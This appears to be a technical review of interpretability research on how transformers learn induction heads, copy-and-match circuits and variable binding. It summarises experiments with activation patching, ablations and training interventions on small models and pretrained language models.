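Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, designed a task that leaves nothing to memorise. The prompt consists of $T$ random vectors $e_1,\dots,e_T$ drawn from a normal distribution, followed by a query

$$e=C\,e_{t_0}+\xi,$$

which is a transformed, noisy version of one of them. The model must output a transformed version of the next vector, $e_{t_0+1}$. The position $t_0$ is random, and nothing marks the right vector except its correlation with the query. This resembles "A 1 B 2 A" with a blurred final A and a new set of tokens in every prompt.

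The loss of a two-layer transformer again plateaued and then dropped. During the drop, one first-layer head came to attend almost entirely to the previous position, and one second-layer head to the vector after the match. Gonon and colleagues repeated this with up to 32 layers and 1,024 vectors. Some settings delayed or prevented the drop, but every model that solved the task had both heads.

A transfer experiment adds to this evidence from attention patterns. Gonon and colleagues froze the attention layers of a trained model, attached new input and output layers, and trained only the new layers on the handwritten characters. The model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation that a new model needed, so the attention layers had evidently learned something that was not specific to Gaussian vectors.

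They also have a theorem about the end of training, for a noise-free version in which the copying head and the value matrix are already in place and only the matching head's query-key matrix $W$ learns. For each prompt and each wrong position $t$, the margin is

$$(e_{t_0}-e_t)^\top W e,$$

the score of the true match minus the score of the wrong one. If the training loss goes to zero and several technical conditions hold, $W$ approaches the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for its length, and keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps $\tau$. The smallest margins then grow like $\tfrac12\ln\tau$, so the attention that leaks to the closest wrong positions shrinks like $1/\sqrt\tau$. Cutting the leak to a tenth takes a hundred times as many steps.

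This explains why attention keeps sharpening after a model has found the match. It doesn't explain the plateau, because the copying head is there from the start. Gonon and colleagues list the sharp drop in deeper models as an open question. The weights also didn't always reach the predicted direction within their training budget. In some runs, the cosine similarity between the two stayed at 0.8 to 0.95.

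Gonon and colleagues also tried a recurrent network and several state-space and convolutional models, all without attention and similar in size to the transformer. These levelled off at a much higher loss, even with 30 times as many training steps.

### A network without attention that binds

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, came to the opposite view of attention. They trained 12-layer transformers with the dimensions of GPT-2 small on up to five million prompts of the form $e_1\,a_1\,e_2\,a_2\,q$, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob". The entities $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the variables, and $q$ repeats one of them. The prompts were built from about 20,000 arbitrary tokens.

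They wanted to know whether the model marks which pair the query belongs to in a way that doesn't depend on the tokens. Such a mark is called a binding ID. To find it, they averaged the residual stream at the last position over many prompts that ask about the first pair, which gives a vector $\bar z_1$, and did the same for the second pair to get $\bar z_2$. Averaging over many entities removes most of what is specific to any one of them. On a new prompt that asks about the first pair, they then replaced

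$$z\;\rightarrow\;z-\bar z_1+\bar z_2$$

and checked whether the answer changed from $a_1$ to $a_2$. The entities in these tests were not among those used for the averages.

| Training condition | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| any token can be an entity or an attribute | 100% |
| every token is always an entity or always an attribute | 44% |
| vocabulary of five tokens | 23% |
| network without attention, large vocabulary | 100% |

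With larger vocabularies, the rate was at or near 100%. Li and Webb conclude that varied data, not the architecture, leads a model to develop such a code.

The transformer's 100% is strong causal evidence that it uses a signal for "first pair" or "second pair". A plain copy-and-match circuit would probably not respond to the swap, because its query vector reflects the variable, which the swap doesn't change. Activation patching also suggests a two-step solution, in which two first-layer heads pass the pair's place in the prompt to the last position, and heads in the third to seventh layers then fetch the attribute. When Li and Webb kept the query the same but switched the order of the pairs, the outputs of the first-layer heads grouped by the pair's place rather than by token.

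But the prompts always have five tokens, so "first pair" could mean "the answer is the second token". The swap therefore can't distinguish an abstract label for a pair from a record of its position.

The swap reveals little about the computation, as the network without attention shows. That network is a stack of eight feed-forward blocks that receives all the tokens at once, in fixed slots, each with its own weights. It could compare the fifth token with the first and the third, then pass on the second or the fourth. This would produce a token-independent signal for the pair without any copying or matching head. Li and Webb leave open how the network actually does it.

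This also makes Li and Webb's result compatible with that of Gonon and colleagues. With two pairs in fixed places, the network has only two comparisons to make. In Gaussian Match-and-Copy, the match can be anywhere in a prompt of up to 1,024 vectors, and the networks that failed there were of different kinds. Li and Webb's experiment doesn't test whether a feed-forward network could handle more bindings or prompts of varying length.

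The lower rates are harder to interpret. With five tokens, there are at most 800 different prompts, few enough to memorise. The 44% may partly reflect how Li and Webb measured it. In their fixed-role experiments, they describe testing on prompts with the roles reversed, so that former attributes serve as entities. If they did so here too, some answers may have failed to flip because the model couldn't handle the reversed prompt in the first place.

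The length of training matters as well, at least in their main task, where the model sees a pattern such as "x y x" or "x y y" and must complete "p q" in the same way. With a vocabulary of 50, the 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy levelled off, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A two-layer model took longer to learn the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb think the larger model had room to learn a statistical shortcut and the smaller one didn't. A low flip rate can therefore mean that a model hasn't developed the code yet.

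In that task, they also varied the transformer's architecture. The flip rate stayed at 100% when they gave each position its own feed-forward weights or used a single matrix for queries, keys and values. It was about 90% when they replaced the dot product in the attention score with a small network. The purely feed-forward network also had a flip rate of 100%, but it took about 40,000 steps to learn the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

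### Predicting the heads in language models

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked when the heads form in models that learn from ordinary text. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly its heads attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current one. From 35 models they fitted the number of training updates at which this attention rises:

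$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the number of texts per update and $C$ is the length of each text in tokens. For $B=16$ and $C=1{,}024$, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. (The paper rounds the constant to 750,000, but $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000. The larger figure would give about 3,700 updates.) Doubling the batch size brings the heads forward by 23% in updates but delays them by 55% in tokens.

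Model size made no significant difference, and the formula held from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because both quantities contain the factor $B\cdot C$, which varies by several orders of magnitude between models.

The heads form after fewer updates when the training texts are longer, because a longer stretch of ordinary text contains more repeated pairs of tokens. No induction heads formed with texts of 16 tokens or fewer. By contrast, in the proof for lookup tasks, a longer prompt delays the heads because every additional binding is a distraction.

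Aoyama and colleagues also generated artificial text in which they controlled frequency, the share of tokens that had already appeared in the text, and reliability, how often a repeated token had the same successor as before. Heads formed at 10% frequency and 80% reliability but not at 80% frequency and 10% reliability, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. A matching head's guess would be right 80% of the time in the first text and 10% in the second, so lookup would help the model much more in the first.

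Retraining small models with one thing changed at a time gives causal evidence about how data affect the circuit. Getting that evidence from large models would be very expensive, but researchers can still test a prediction about timing on a large model if its developers saved it often enough during training. Aoyama and colleagues could do this with the Pythia models, but the first saved version of the OLMo models had already been trained on 4 billion tokens, which was probably too late to observe the heads forming.

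Predicting where the circuit will form, or which circuit it will be, is much harder. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, compared with three in Musat and colleagues' model. The training data can also change the solution even when the architecture stays the same. Li and Webb trained models with the dimensions of GPT-2 small on a pattern task and found only one of the three kinds of head that earlier work had identified in pretrained language models on a similar task. Their models instead applied the pattern by rotating vectors in the residual stream. A circuit found in a small model trained on one task is therefore a hypothesis about a language model, and researchers need to check it by intervening on the language model itself.

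## Models trained on variable assignments and equations

A program can set one variable equal to another. After "b=8", "q=b" and "z=q", finding the value of z takes three hops: from z to q, from q to b and from b to 8. A model trained on programs or equations therefore has to chain lookups and sometimes calculate with the values it finds.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer from random weights on 17-line programs. Each of the first 16 lines sets a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the last line, such as "#z:", is a query for one variable's value. Each character is one token. A line can refer only to variables defined in earlier lines, so the first line always assigns a digit.

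The queried variable is one to four hops from its value, with equal numbers of programs for each distance. The remaining lines are distractors that either form separate chains or branch off the correct one. In early experiments with simpler programs, models could succeed by picking the number at the end of the longest chain, so Wu and colleagues gave most programs several long chains. When a line refers to an earlier variable, their generator is 27 times as likely to pick a variable three hops from its value as a variable one hop away.

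The model has 12 layers with 8 heads each and 37.8 million parameters. It trained on 450,000 programs.

### A shortcut that survives training

For the first 800 training steps, accuracy stayed around 12%. The model had learned to answer with a digit, but not which one. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, because the model started answering with the number on line 1, or sometimes the one on line 2. It got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2.

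This shortcut works so well because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. At this stage, the model did better on programs with more hops than on one-hop programs, where the answer can be on any line. Accuracy began to rise again around step 14,000 and went above 99.9% on programs the model hadn't seen.

All six training runs went through the same three stages. Another model, trained without 10% of the possible pairs of variable and number, did about as well on those pairs, so it hadn't simply memorised the pairs it was trained on.

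The final model still uses the line-1 shortcut, but the line-2 shortcut faded during training. Wu and colleagues showed that the line-1 shortcut remains by activation patching, using a second version of each program with a different number at the start of the queried chain. When the answer to a multi-hop program was on line 1, the number moved to the final colon in the first layer without passing through the other lines. Patching the colon just after this step changed the answer to the new number in over 80% of cases.

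Changing the length of the program also reveals the shortcut. When the answer is on line 2 or later, the model handles programs of 2 to 25 lines. When it is on line 1, accuracy drops sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The accuracy of over 99.9% doesn't reflect this weakness because all the programs in that test have the same length.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model built its general method on top of the shortcut and overrides the shortcut only when necessary. This differs from the usual account of such sudden improvements, in which a model drops its shortcuts once it learns a better method.

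### Following one number through the layers

For "b=8", "q=b", "z=q" and "#z:", patching affects the answer at the right-hand side of each assignment and at the last two tokens of the question. The number moves along these positions:

1. Head 6.5 (head 5 in layer 6) and, to a lesser extent, head 7.7 carry out the first hop, which brings the 8 to the "b" in "q=b".
2. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 carry out most of the second and third hops. The 8 moves to the "q" in "z=q" and then to the z in the question, where Wu and colleagues place the final match, in layer 10.
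3. Heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 move the 8 to the colon, where the model has to answer.

Each hop resembles the matching step of a copy-and-match circuit. For this to work, the position of the "8" must also contain the name b, and the "b" in "q=b" must contain the name q. The full process would then look like this:

| | "8" in b=8 | "b" in q=b | "q" in z=q | "z" in #z: |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name copied from the left-hand side | b | q | z | – |
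| name to look up | – | b | q | z |
| number at the start | 8 | – | – | – |
| number after the first hop | 8 | 8 | – | – |
| number after the second hop | 8 | 8 | 8 | – |
| number after the third hop | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

After the first hop, the second column has the same form as the first, with a name and a number, so a head that can read one can also read the other. This fits the finding that head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops.

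Wu and colleagues tested whether the right-hand positions hold names and numbers separately. They reduced the 512 dimensions of the residual stream to the 256 directions along which the activations varied most. They then trained one classifier to predict the number and another to predict the name on the left-hand side, making both rely on as few directions as possible. The number classifier used 10 directions and the name classifier used 26.

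They then swapped only these directions between two programs that differed in a number or a name. The swaps succeeded in 92.17% of cases for numbers and 87.08% for names, which is causal evidence that the model uses both. The result for names matters more for the copying step, because the token "8" doesn't itself contain the name b, so an earlier head must have copied it there. The patching experiments couldn't identify that head because both runs contained the same names and differed only in the number.

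### Chains of four hops and more

In four-hop programs, Wu and colleagues can trace the number only partway through the chain. Unless the answer is on line 1, the number reaches the right-hand side of the second assignment in the chain, but patching has no clear effect at the later ones. They suggest that longer chains are harder to track. But the model answers these programs almost perfectly, so the number must reach the end somehow.

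Several positions may hold the number at once, so that replacing it at one of them doesn't change the answer. Alternatively, the number may move forward only one hop, and the model may trace the remaining hops back from the question. For "b=8", "q=b", "z=q" and "w=z", the model could first copy the 8 to "q=b". At the question, it could then trace w to z and z to q, and fetch the 8 from "q=b". Patching several positions together would test the first explanation, and patching names instead of numbers would test the second.

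The model also did well on chains of up to 13 hops when the answer wasn't on the first two lines, although it had trained on chains of at most four. It has only 12 layers, so it can't follow 13 hops at one per layer. It may combine hops, as in the constructions whose depth grows with $\log k$. These programs have little room for distractors, though. If they also had 16 assignments, at most three lines of a 13-hop program were outside the chain.

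### Looking up numbers to add

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a model on prompts like "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?". This takes only one hop, but the model has to add the number it finds to another one. The sums are modulo 59, so they start again from 0 after 58. The model has two layers with one head each, and a feed-forward layer only after the second. The prompt is shortened to "c 1 b 17 a 42 + b 19 =", with padding at random places.

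The circuit is close to the hand-built one for "A=1 B=2 A=":

- In the first layer, each assigned number copies the variable just before it, and the final "=" copies both items to be added.
- In the second layer, the "=" attends to the numbers whose copied variables match its own.
- The feed-forward layer adds the two numbers.

This model learned both kinds of copying from a random start, whereas Chen and Zou preset the first layer of theirs. A single head does all the copying, partly because the final "=" always attends to the same two positions in the prompt. That attention pattern would probably fail if the prompt had a different layout.

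Exoo and colleagues inferred the lookup from the attention maps and the weights. In the second layer, the attention score between two copied variables is highest when they are the same. They tested the addition more directly by running that part of the model alone. Given any two numbers, it produced the right sum 99.94% of the time. The full model was over 98% accurate, and 99.6% accurate when a variable appeared in a position in the sum that it had never occupied during training.

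*Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (Yin and Wang, 2025) studies a related task with chains of variables. Its attention maps also show the first layer collecting variables and the second layer matching on them.

### Equations that depend on each other

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied longer systems of equations modulo 23. For example, if $x_7=20$ and $x_{42}=2$, then $x_7+x_{42}=x_{23}$ gives $x_{23}=22$, which later equations may use.

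Their model applies the same two layers repeatedly. On the first pass it fills in the variables that are assigned a number, on the second it solves the equations that depend only on those, and so on. Two features of the design push it towards this method. During training, the model has to give the right value after each pass for every variable it could have reached by then. It also rounds its state at every position after each pass to a discrete code with separate parts for a variable's name and value, so small errors can't build up.

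The model was trained on systems of up to 32 variables. The version that Altabaa and colleagues analysed, the best from several random starts, completely solved 99.98% of the larger test problems, which had up to 128 variables. An ordinary transformer trained to write out its steps became unreliable beyond about 40 variables.

To find the circuit, they added an equation such as $x_{91}+x_{88}+x_{55}=x_{30}$ to the end of a problem and examined the position of $x_{30}$, where the model computes the result. They tested three claims:

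| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer heads copy the names of the three variables | Change one name and measure how much each head's output varies | Two heads respond to the first name, two to the second and four to the third |
| Second-layer heads copy their values | Keep the names and change one value through the earlier equations | Three heads respond to the first value, two to the second and five to the third |
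| The feed-forward layer adds the values | Try all combinations of three values | Wave patterns that depend on the sum of the three grow stronger through the layer |

The weights support the first two claims. The first-layer heads amplify the part of the code that holds the name by a factor of about 15 and the other parts by about 5. The second layer most strongly amplifies the part that holds the value.

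The waves in the third row repeat every 23 steps, so a sum of 24 ends up at the same point as 1. This makes them suitable for addition modulo 23.

These experiments change the input and record which heads respond, so they show what each head's output depends on, but not how the answer would change without that head. The model's mistakes give some evidence on this. Altabaa and colleagues found 40 errors in 23,000 test sequences. In 9 of them the first-layer heads attended to the wrong place, in 1 the second layer failed to copy the right value, and in the other 30 both steps worked but the addition was wrong.

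The circuit again copies and then matches, with a group of heads for each variable. But the separate codes for names and values were part of the design, so this study provides less evidence than Wu and colleagues' study about how an ordinary transformer would store a binding.

### Symbols that change meaning in every prompt

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) uses symbols whose meanings change from prompt to prompt, unlike the numbers in the equations above. Each prompt consists of facts such as "kc=f", which means that combining k and c gives f. The facts follow the rules of a group, a set of elements with an operation like adding hours on a clock. Each prompt assigns the 16 symbols to new elements. The model has four layers with eight heads each and was trained on prompts of 200 facts.

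If the prompt already contains "kc=f", the model can complete "kc=" with an ordinary lookup, treating the pair "kc" as the variable. Head 3.6, in the last layer, is mainly responsible for this lookup. Todd and colleagues took its output from prompts where the model could copy the answer and patched that output into prompts where the model couldn't. This raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. Todd and colleagues call head 3.6 a copying head because it copies the answer, but it acts as a matching head in the circuit.

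If the prompt contains only "ck=f", the same head uses that fact instead, with an average effect of 0.48. This gives the right answer when the order of the two symbols doesn't matter. In groups where it does, the head still favours the symbol it attends to most in 97% of cases, but that symbol is the right answer in only 32.5%. When Todd and colleagues added a false fact, "kc=j", to a prompt with "kc=f", the head raised the scores of both f and j.

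The model can also answer questions when neither version of the fact is in the prompt. Todd and colleagues tested three other strategies:

- **Identity.** One element of every group leaves the others unchanged, like 0 in addition. If the prompt contains "fk=k", then f is that element, so "fc=" must be c.
- **Cancellation.** Combining k with different elements always gives different results. In a group with only k, c and f, the facts "kk=c" and "kf=k" rule out c and k as answers to "kc=", which leaves f.
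- **Associativity.** The facts "ab=x", "by=d" and "ad=z" together give "xy=z", because (ab)y equals a(by).

They then built prompts for each strategy and removed any fact that the model could have copied:

| Way to find the answer | 5 facts | 50 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| copying the same fact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| copying the reversed fact | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| identity | 94% | 99% | 98% |
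| cancellation | 57% | 97% | 76% |
| associativity | 65% | 60.2% | 40% |

On random prompts where copying was impossible, the model's accuracy averaged 87.3% across prompt lengths. The identity rule could solve 28.7% of these prompts, cancellation another 39.1% and associativity another 16.9%. The rule percentages don't measure how often the model used each rule.

Interventions give stronger evidence for two of the strategies. For identity, one head raises the scores of both symbols in the question, and head 3.6 lowers the score of the identity element. Todd and colleagues found a direction in the output of the last attention layer that controls the raising of both scores. When they pushed the output along this direction in 5,000 prompts whose answer was neither symbol, the model answered with one of the two 99.2% of the time. When they also added a false fact that made the left-hand symbol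 look like the identity, the model chose the right-hand symbol 96.1% of the time.

For cancellation, the researchers found a 16-dimensional subspace that represents which symbols belong to the same group. Swapping it between prompts changed the answer as predicted in 99.8% of cases, although they had trained the subspace to have this effect. The model also did well with quasigroups, structures it had never seen, when cancellation was enough to answer the question. It had much more trouble with quasigroups on other questions that it couldn't answer by copying.

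The model learned to copy first, then to use identity and cancellation reliably, and finally to use associativity. Even a two-layer version reached 93.5% accuracy on questions it couldn't answer by copying, compared with 99.4% for a four-layer version. So a model that has learned to look up facts may also use other methods.

### Carrying values forward or searching back

A model can follow a chain like "b=8", "q=b", "z=q" in two ways. It can carry the number forward, so that the line "q=b" already holds the 8 before the model reads the question. Or it can start at the question and search back from z to q, then to b, then to 8.

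Patching can show whether a model searches back for a number or carries it forward. If the model only searched back, the number would stay on its own line until the last step. The "b" in "q=b" would then have the same activations whatever the number was, and patching that position would not change the answer. In Wu and colleagues' model, patching it does change the answer, so this model carries numbers forward, at least for chains of two or three hops where the shortcut doesn't apply.

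In a causal model, the activations on the first 16 lines are the same whichever variable the last line queries. The model can't yet distinguish relevant chains from distractors, so if it carries numbers forward, it has to do so for every chain. Wu and colleagues, however, suggest that it tracks only the relevant bindings. They base this partly on linear probes, which could recover the values of all variables from a single vector at the end of a line in at most 8.90% of cases. But if each line stores its own binding, as the patching results suggest, no single vector needs to contain them all.

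Resolving every line doesn't take extra layers, because a transformer processes all positions in parallel. At one hop per layer, carrying values forward and searching backward need about the same depth. The model has to copy the 8 to "q=b" before it can copy it to "z=q", and a backward search has to find q before it can look up b. Carrying values forward helps when there are several questions about the same program, since each then needs only one more lookup.

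The two methods can also give different answers:

| Program | Carrying forward | Searching back |
|---|---|---|
| b=8, q=b, #q: | 8 | 8 |
| b=8, q=b, b=3, #q: | 8 | 3, if the latest value of b wins |
| q=b, b=8, #q: | no number to carry yet | 8 |

In the second program, most programming languages would give 8, because q received its value before b changed. Carrying forward gives 8 automatically, because the causal mask stops the earlier line from attending to "b=3". A backward search would also have to track when each assignment happened. The third program isn't valid in most programming languages, but people often write equations in this order, and a backward search handles it better. In Wu and colleagues' programs, every variable has a value before another line refers to it, so carrying forward always works.

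The model that Exoo and colleagues trained searches back from the final "=", but its prompts have only one hop, so it has no value to carry from one assignment to the next. On each pass, Altabaa and colleagues' model searches back from an equation for its inputs, and over several passes it also carries the results forward through the system of equations. Its training rewarded exactly this order. Wu and colleagues trained their model only to predict the next token, so their result is better evidence that a transformer can learn to carry values forward without being trained directly to do so.

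*Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) predicts a form of backward search. In this theory, attention first learns to fetch the intermediate item in a chain, and a deeper layer then uses that item to fetch the value. The prediction assumes that links to intermediate items are easier to learn than links to specific values.

Pretrained language models may also carry values along a program, as small models trained for the purpose do. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) describes a similar relay in pretrained models. By default, these models do only a short computation on chains of assignments, but a small trained change to the otherwise frozen weights lets them use a longer relay.

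## Copying and matching heads in pretrained language models

Ordinary text contains few prompts like "A=1 B=2 A=" but a lot of repetition. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages for training language models, appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch. Induction heads therefore lower the loss on such text, even if nobody trains the model on lookup.

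In 2022, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers of different sizes through training. They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as predicting tokens better when more text precedes them. Later experiments support the narrower claim that models rely heavily on these heads when repeating something from the prompt.

### Scoring heads on random tokens

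It is hard to recognise an induction head from the weights of a large model, so Olsson and colleagues define it by its behaviour. They draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the rarest, and show the model this sequence four times in a row. Each head gets two scores:

- **Prefix matching** is the average attention from a token to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats. In "q m x d q m x d", the second q should attend to the first m.
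- **Copying** measures how far the head raises the score of the token it attends to, compared with other tokens. They calculate it on a single random sequence, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well by relying on pairs the model memorised in training. But a high score doesn't show how the head finds the right position. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism, which they call pointer arithmetic. In "A 1 B 2 A", an early head attends from the last A to the first A and copies its position, 0. A later head adds one to this number and attends to position 1, where the "1" is. No information about A moves to that position, so the model gets the right answer without storing the binding there. A copy-and-match circuit would get the same two scores.

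The evidence for the mechanism is better in small models. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing the attention patterns of two-layer attention-only models with idealised ones. Exact previous-token attention made up for 99% of the damage from ablating the copying head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, made up for about 65%. Also matching the last two tokens added another 10%.

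### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was below 0.15 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. It then rose quickly to about 0.4, which means the model gives the right token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The rise happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. Induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models didn't develop induction heads or much in-context learning.

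On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, for example, the models were better after the change at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

So far this is a correlation. Olsson and colleagues note that they had only 14 or 15 saved versions of each large model, too few to show that the two changes happened at exactly the same time. They also note that both changes could have a common cause. For example, the model might be learning at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would help with much more than induction.

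They therefore changed the architecture to see whether in-context learning would follow. Each head's key vectors became a mixture of the keys at the current and the preceding position:

$$k_j' = s\,k_j+(1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

where the model learns a number $s$ between 0 and 1 for each head. This supplies the copying step for free, much like the later architecture of Maitra and colleagues. One-layer models now showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier. This is causal evidence that access to the previous token can bring about the improvement, but only for one- and two-layer models. The change could also help heads that do something other than induction.

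### What the ablations cover

Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations on models with one to six layers. In attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Ablating most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score, apparently because repetition helps a model more when its ordinary predictions are worse.

The main results come from running each model twice, first to save its attention patterns, and then with those patterns frozen and a head's output set to zero. Removing a previous-token head this way leaves the matching head's attention unchanged, so the ablations test what the matching head reads out but not whether it depends on the copying head.

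Feed-forward layers make the results harder to interpret, since such a layer might use the outputs of two heads but manage with one. The larger models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, had no ablations at all because of the cost. Olsson and colleagues rate their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
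| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The largest model also has heads that do more than repeat text. One head attends to the matching word when the same sentence appears in English, French and German. Another works on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Both heads have high prefix-matching scores on random tokens (0.85 and 0.94), although the translation head's copying score is only 0.20. These few selected heads show that a model can do such tasks this way, but not how much of its in-context learning works like this.

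### Training without a reward for repetition

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the link to in-context learning with HAPAX, a training method that ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair already seen in the same text. If "Mr Dursley" occurs twice, the second "Dursley" doesn't count towards the loss. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss. They trained two models, each with one billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX.

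| Measure | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads whose prefix matching ever exceeded 80%, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy on 34 tasks, standard examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Accuracy on 34 tasks, right answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A model that ignored the same number of tokens at random repeated almost as well as the ordinary one (93.5%), so the effect on repetition comes from which tokens HAPAX ignores. The gap narrowed later in training, but HAPAX accuracy was still 66% lower at the end.

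The 34 tasks require the model to answer from its own knowledge. For example, it should complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". HAPAX left this ability largely intact. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues kept the right answer out of the examples, the ordinary model got much worse. Its accuracy on three sentence-level tasks fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, so most of its apparent success on them came from repeating answers from the prompt.

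They also recalculated the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens using only tokens that repetition couldn't predict, and the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared. The improvement that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to be mostly better repetition, and it is a poor guide to when other kinds of in-context learning develop.

Other heads seem to matter more for tasks like the one with capitals. Function-vector heads produce an output that specifies the task for later layers. According to Şahin and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt found in 2025 that these heads have a larger causal effect on tasks like this than induction heads do. Function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX, and the model still depended on them.

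In the HAPAX experiment, accuracy was low in both models, and the main comparison uses one training run of each kind. A larger pair with 2.8 billion parameters and two further runs showed similar trends. One strong matching head also remained, so the experiment can't rule out that these tasks need some matching.

### Why some matching survives

HAPAX removes the reward for completing repeated pairs, but previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word that spans several tokens. Once these heads exist, later heads may match on the information they copy by chance. To test this, Şahin and colleagues took the fourth layer's output from the ordinary model at step 5,000, when that layer already contained previous-token heads, and inserted it into the same model with its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained later layers rose from 0.076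 to 0.122. The three highest-scoring heads after this change were also among the five best in the finished model.

The increase is small and leaves the scores far below those of a real induction head. It suggests that random starting weights influence which heads end up matching, but not that they are enough to produce matching.

Similar tokens also let training reward some repetition. "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.84, so a model can learn from one how to repeat the other. A stricter version of HAPAX, which also ignored pairs of similar tokens, ignored 52.5% of the training data in total and lowered repetition accuracy by 89%.

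Many of the surviving heads match without copying. Six of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the score of the token they should have copied, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

### Giving the model another way to copy

Godey and Artzi kept the reward for repetition but gave the model a separate module for it. After the last layer, the module compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier positions. This gives each earlier position $\tau$ a weight $\alpha(\tau)$. The probability of a token $v$ is then

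$$p(v)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v)+\lambda\sum_{\tau:\,x_\tau=v}\alpha(\tau),$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary prediction, $x_\tau$ is the token at position $\tau$, and the model decides at each position how large $\lambda$ should be. In "A 1 B 2 A", weight on the position of "1" directly raises the probability of "1".

The module in effect contains a matching head and its readout but no copying head, so earlier layers still have to record the A at the position of the "1".

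Godey and Artzi counted the heads in 1.7-billion-parameter models that put more than 30% of their attention on the right token when a random sequence repeats. When 64 random tokens were shown twice, the models with the module had 4 such heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. The models with the module were also better at repeating. With a 2,048-token prompt, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 nats on the repeated half, worse than the 10.8 nats for uniform guessing, while the one with the module was almost perfect.

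HAPAX removes the benefit of copying, and the module provides that benefit by other means. Both lead to fewer induction heads, which supports the view that these heads form because copying lowers the loss. However, the count of 4 depends on the 30% threshold and measures only attention.

The module may also affect the heads indirectly. A model's output layer normally passes back less than 1% of the training signal, measured by the size of the gradient, and the module gives that signal a second path. When Godey and Artzi blocked this path, most of the module's benefits disappeared. The remaining layers therefore receive a different training signal, which could change how many induction heads they form even if the module took over none of the copying.

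### When copying gives the wrong answer

Copying can also lead a model to the wrong answer. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should answer "Mary". Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found in *Copying Before Suppression* that the Pythia models go through a period early in training when they choose "John" instead. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct one of the two names only 31.7% of the time. Its general loss kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Accuracy also fell below 50% in nine other training runs of the same model.

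To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that seemed to push the model towards the repeated name. On new prompts, they replaced each head's output with its average over prompts without a repeated name. This improved the answers at all three model sizes:

| Parameters | Score of right name minus wrong name at the low point | Change after replacing the heads' output | Difference after transplanting a mature head |
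|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.75 | +0.80 | +0.85 |
| 410 million | −0.70 | +0.29 | +1.88 |
| 1 billion | −0.54 | +0.38 | +0.98 |

They then swapped the name that the heads read at John's first mention and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The heads' contribution changed to match the new name, so the heads do carry the name itself.

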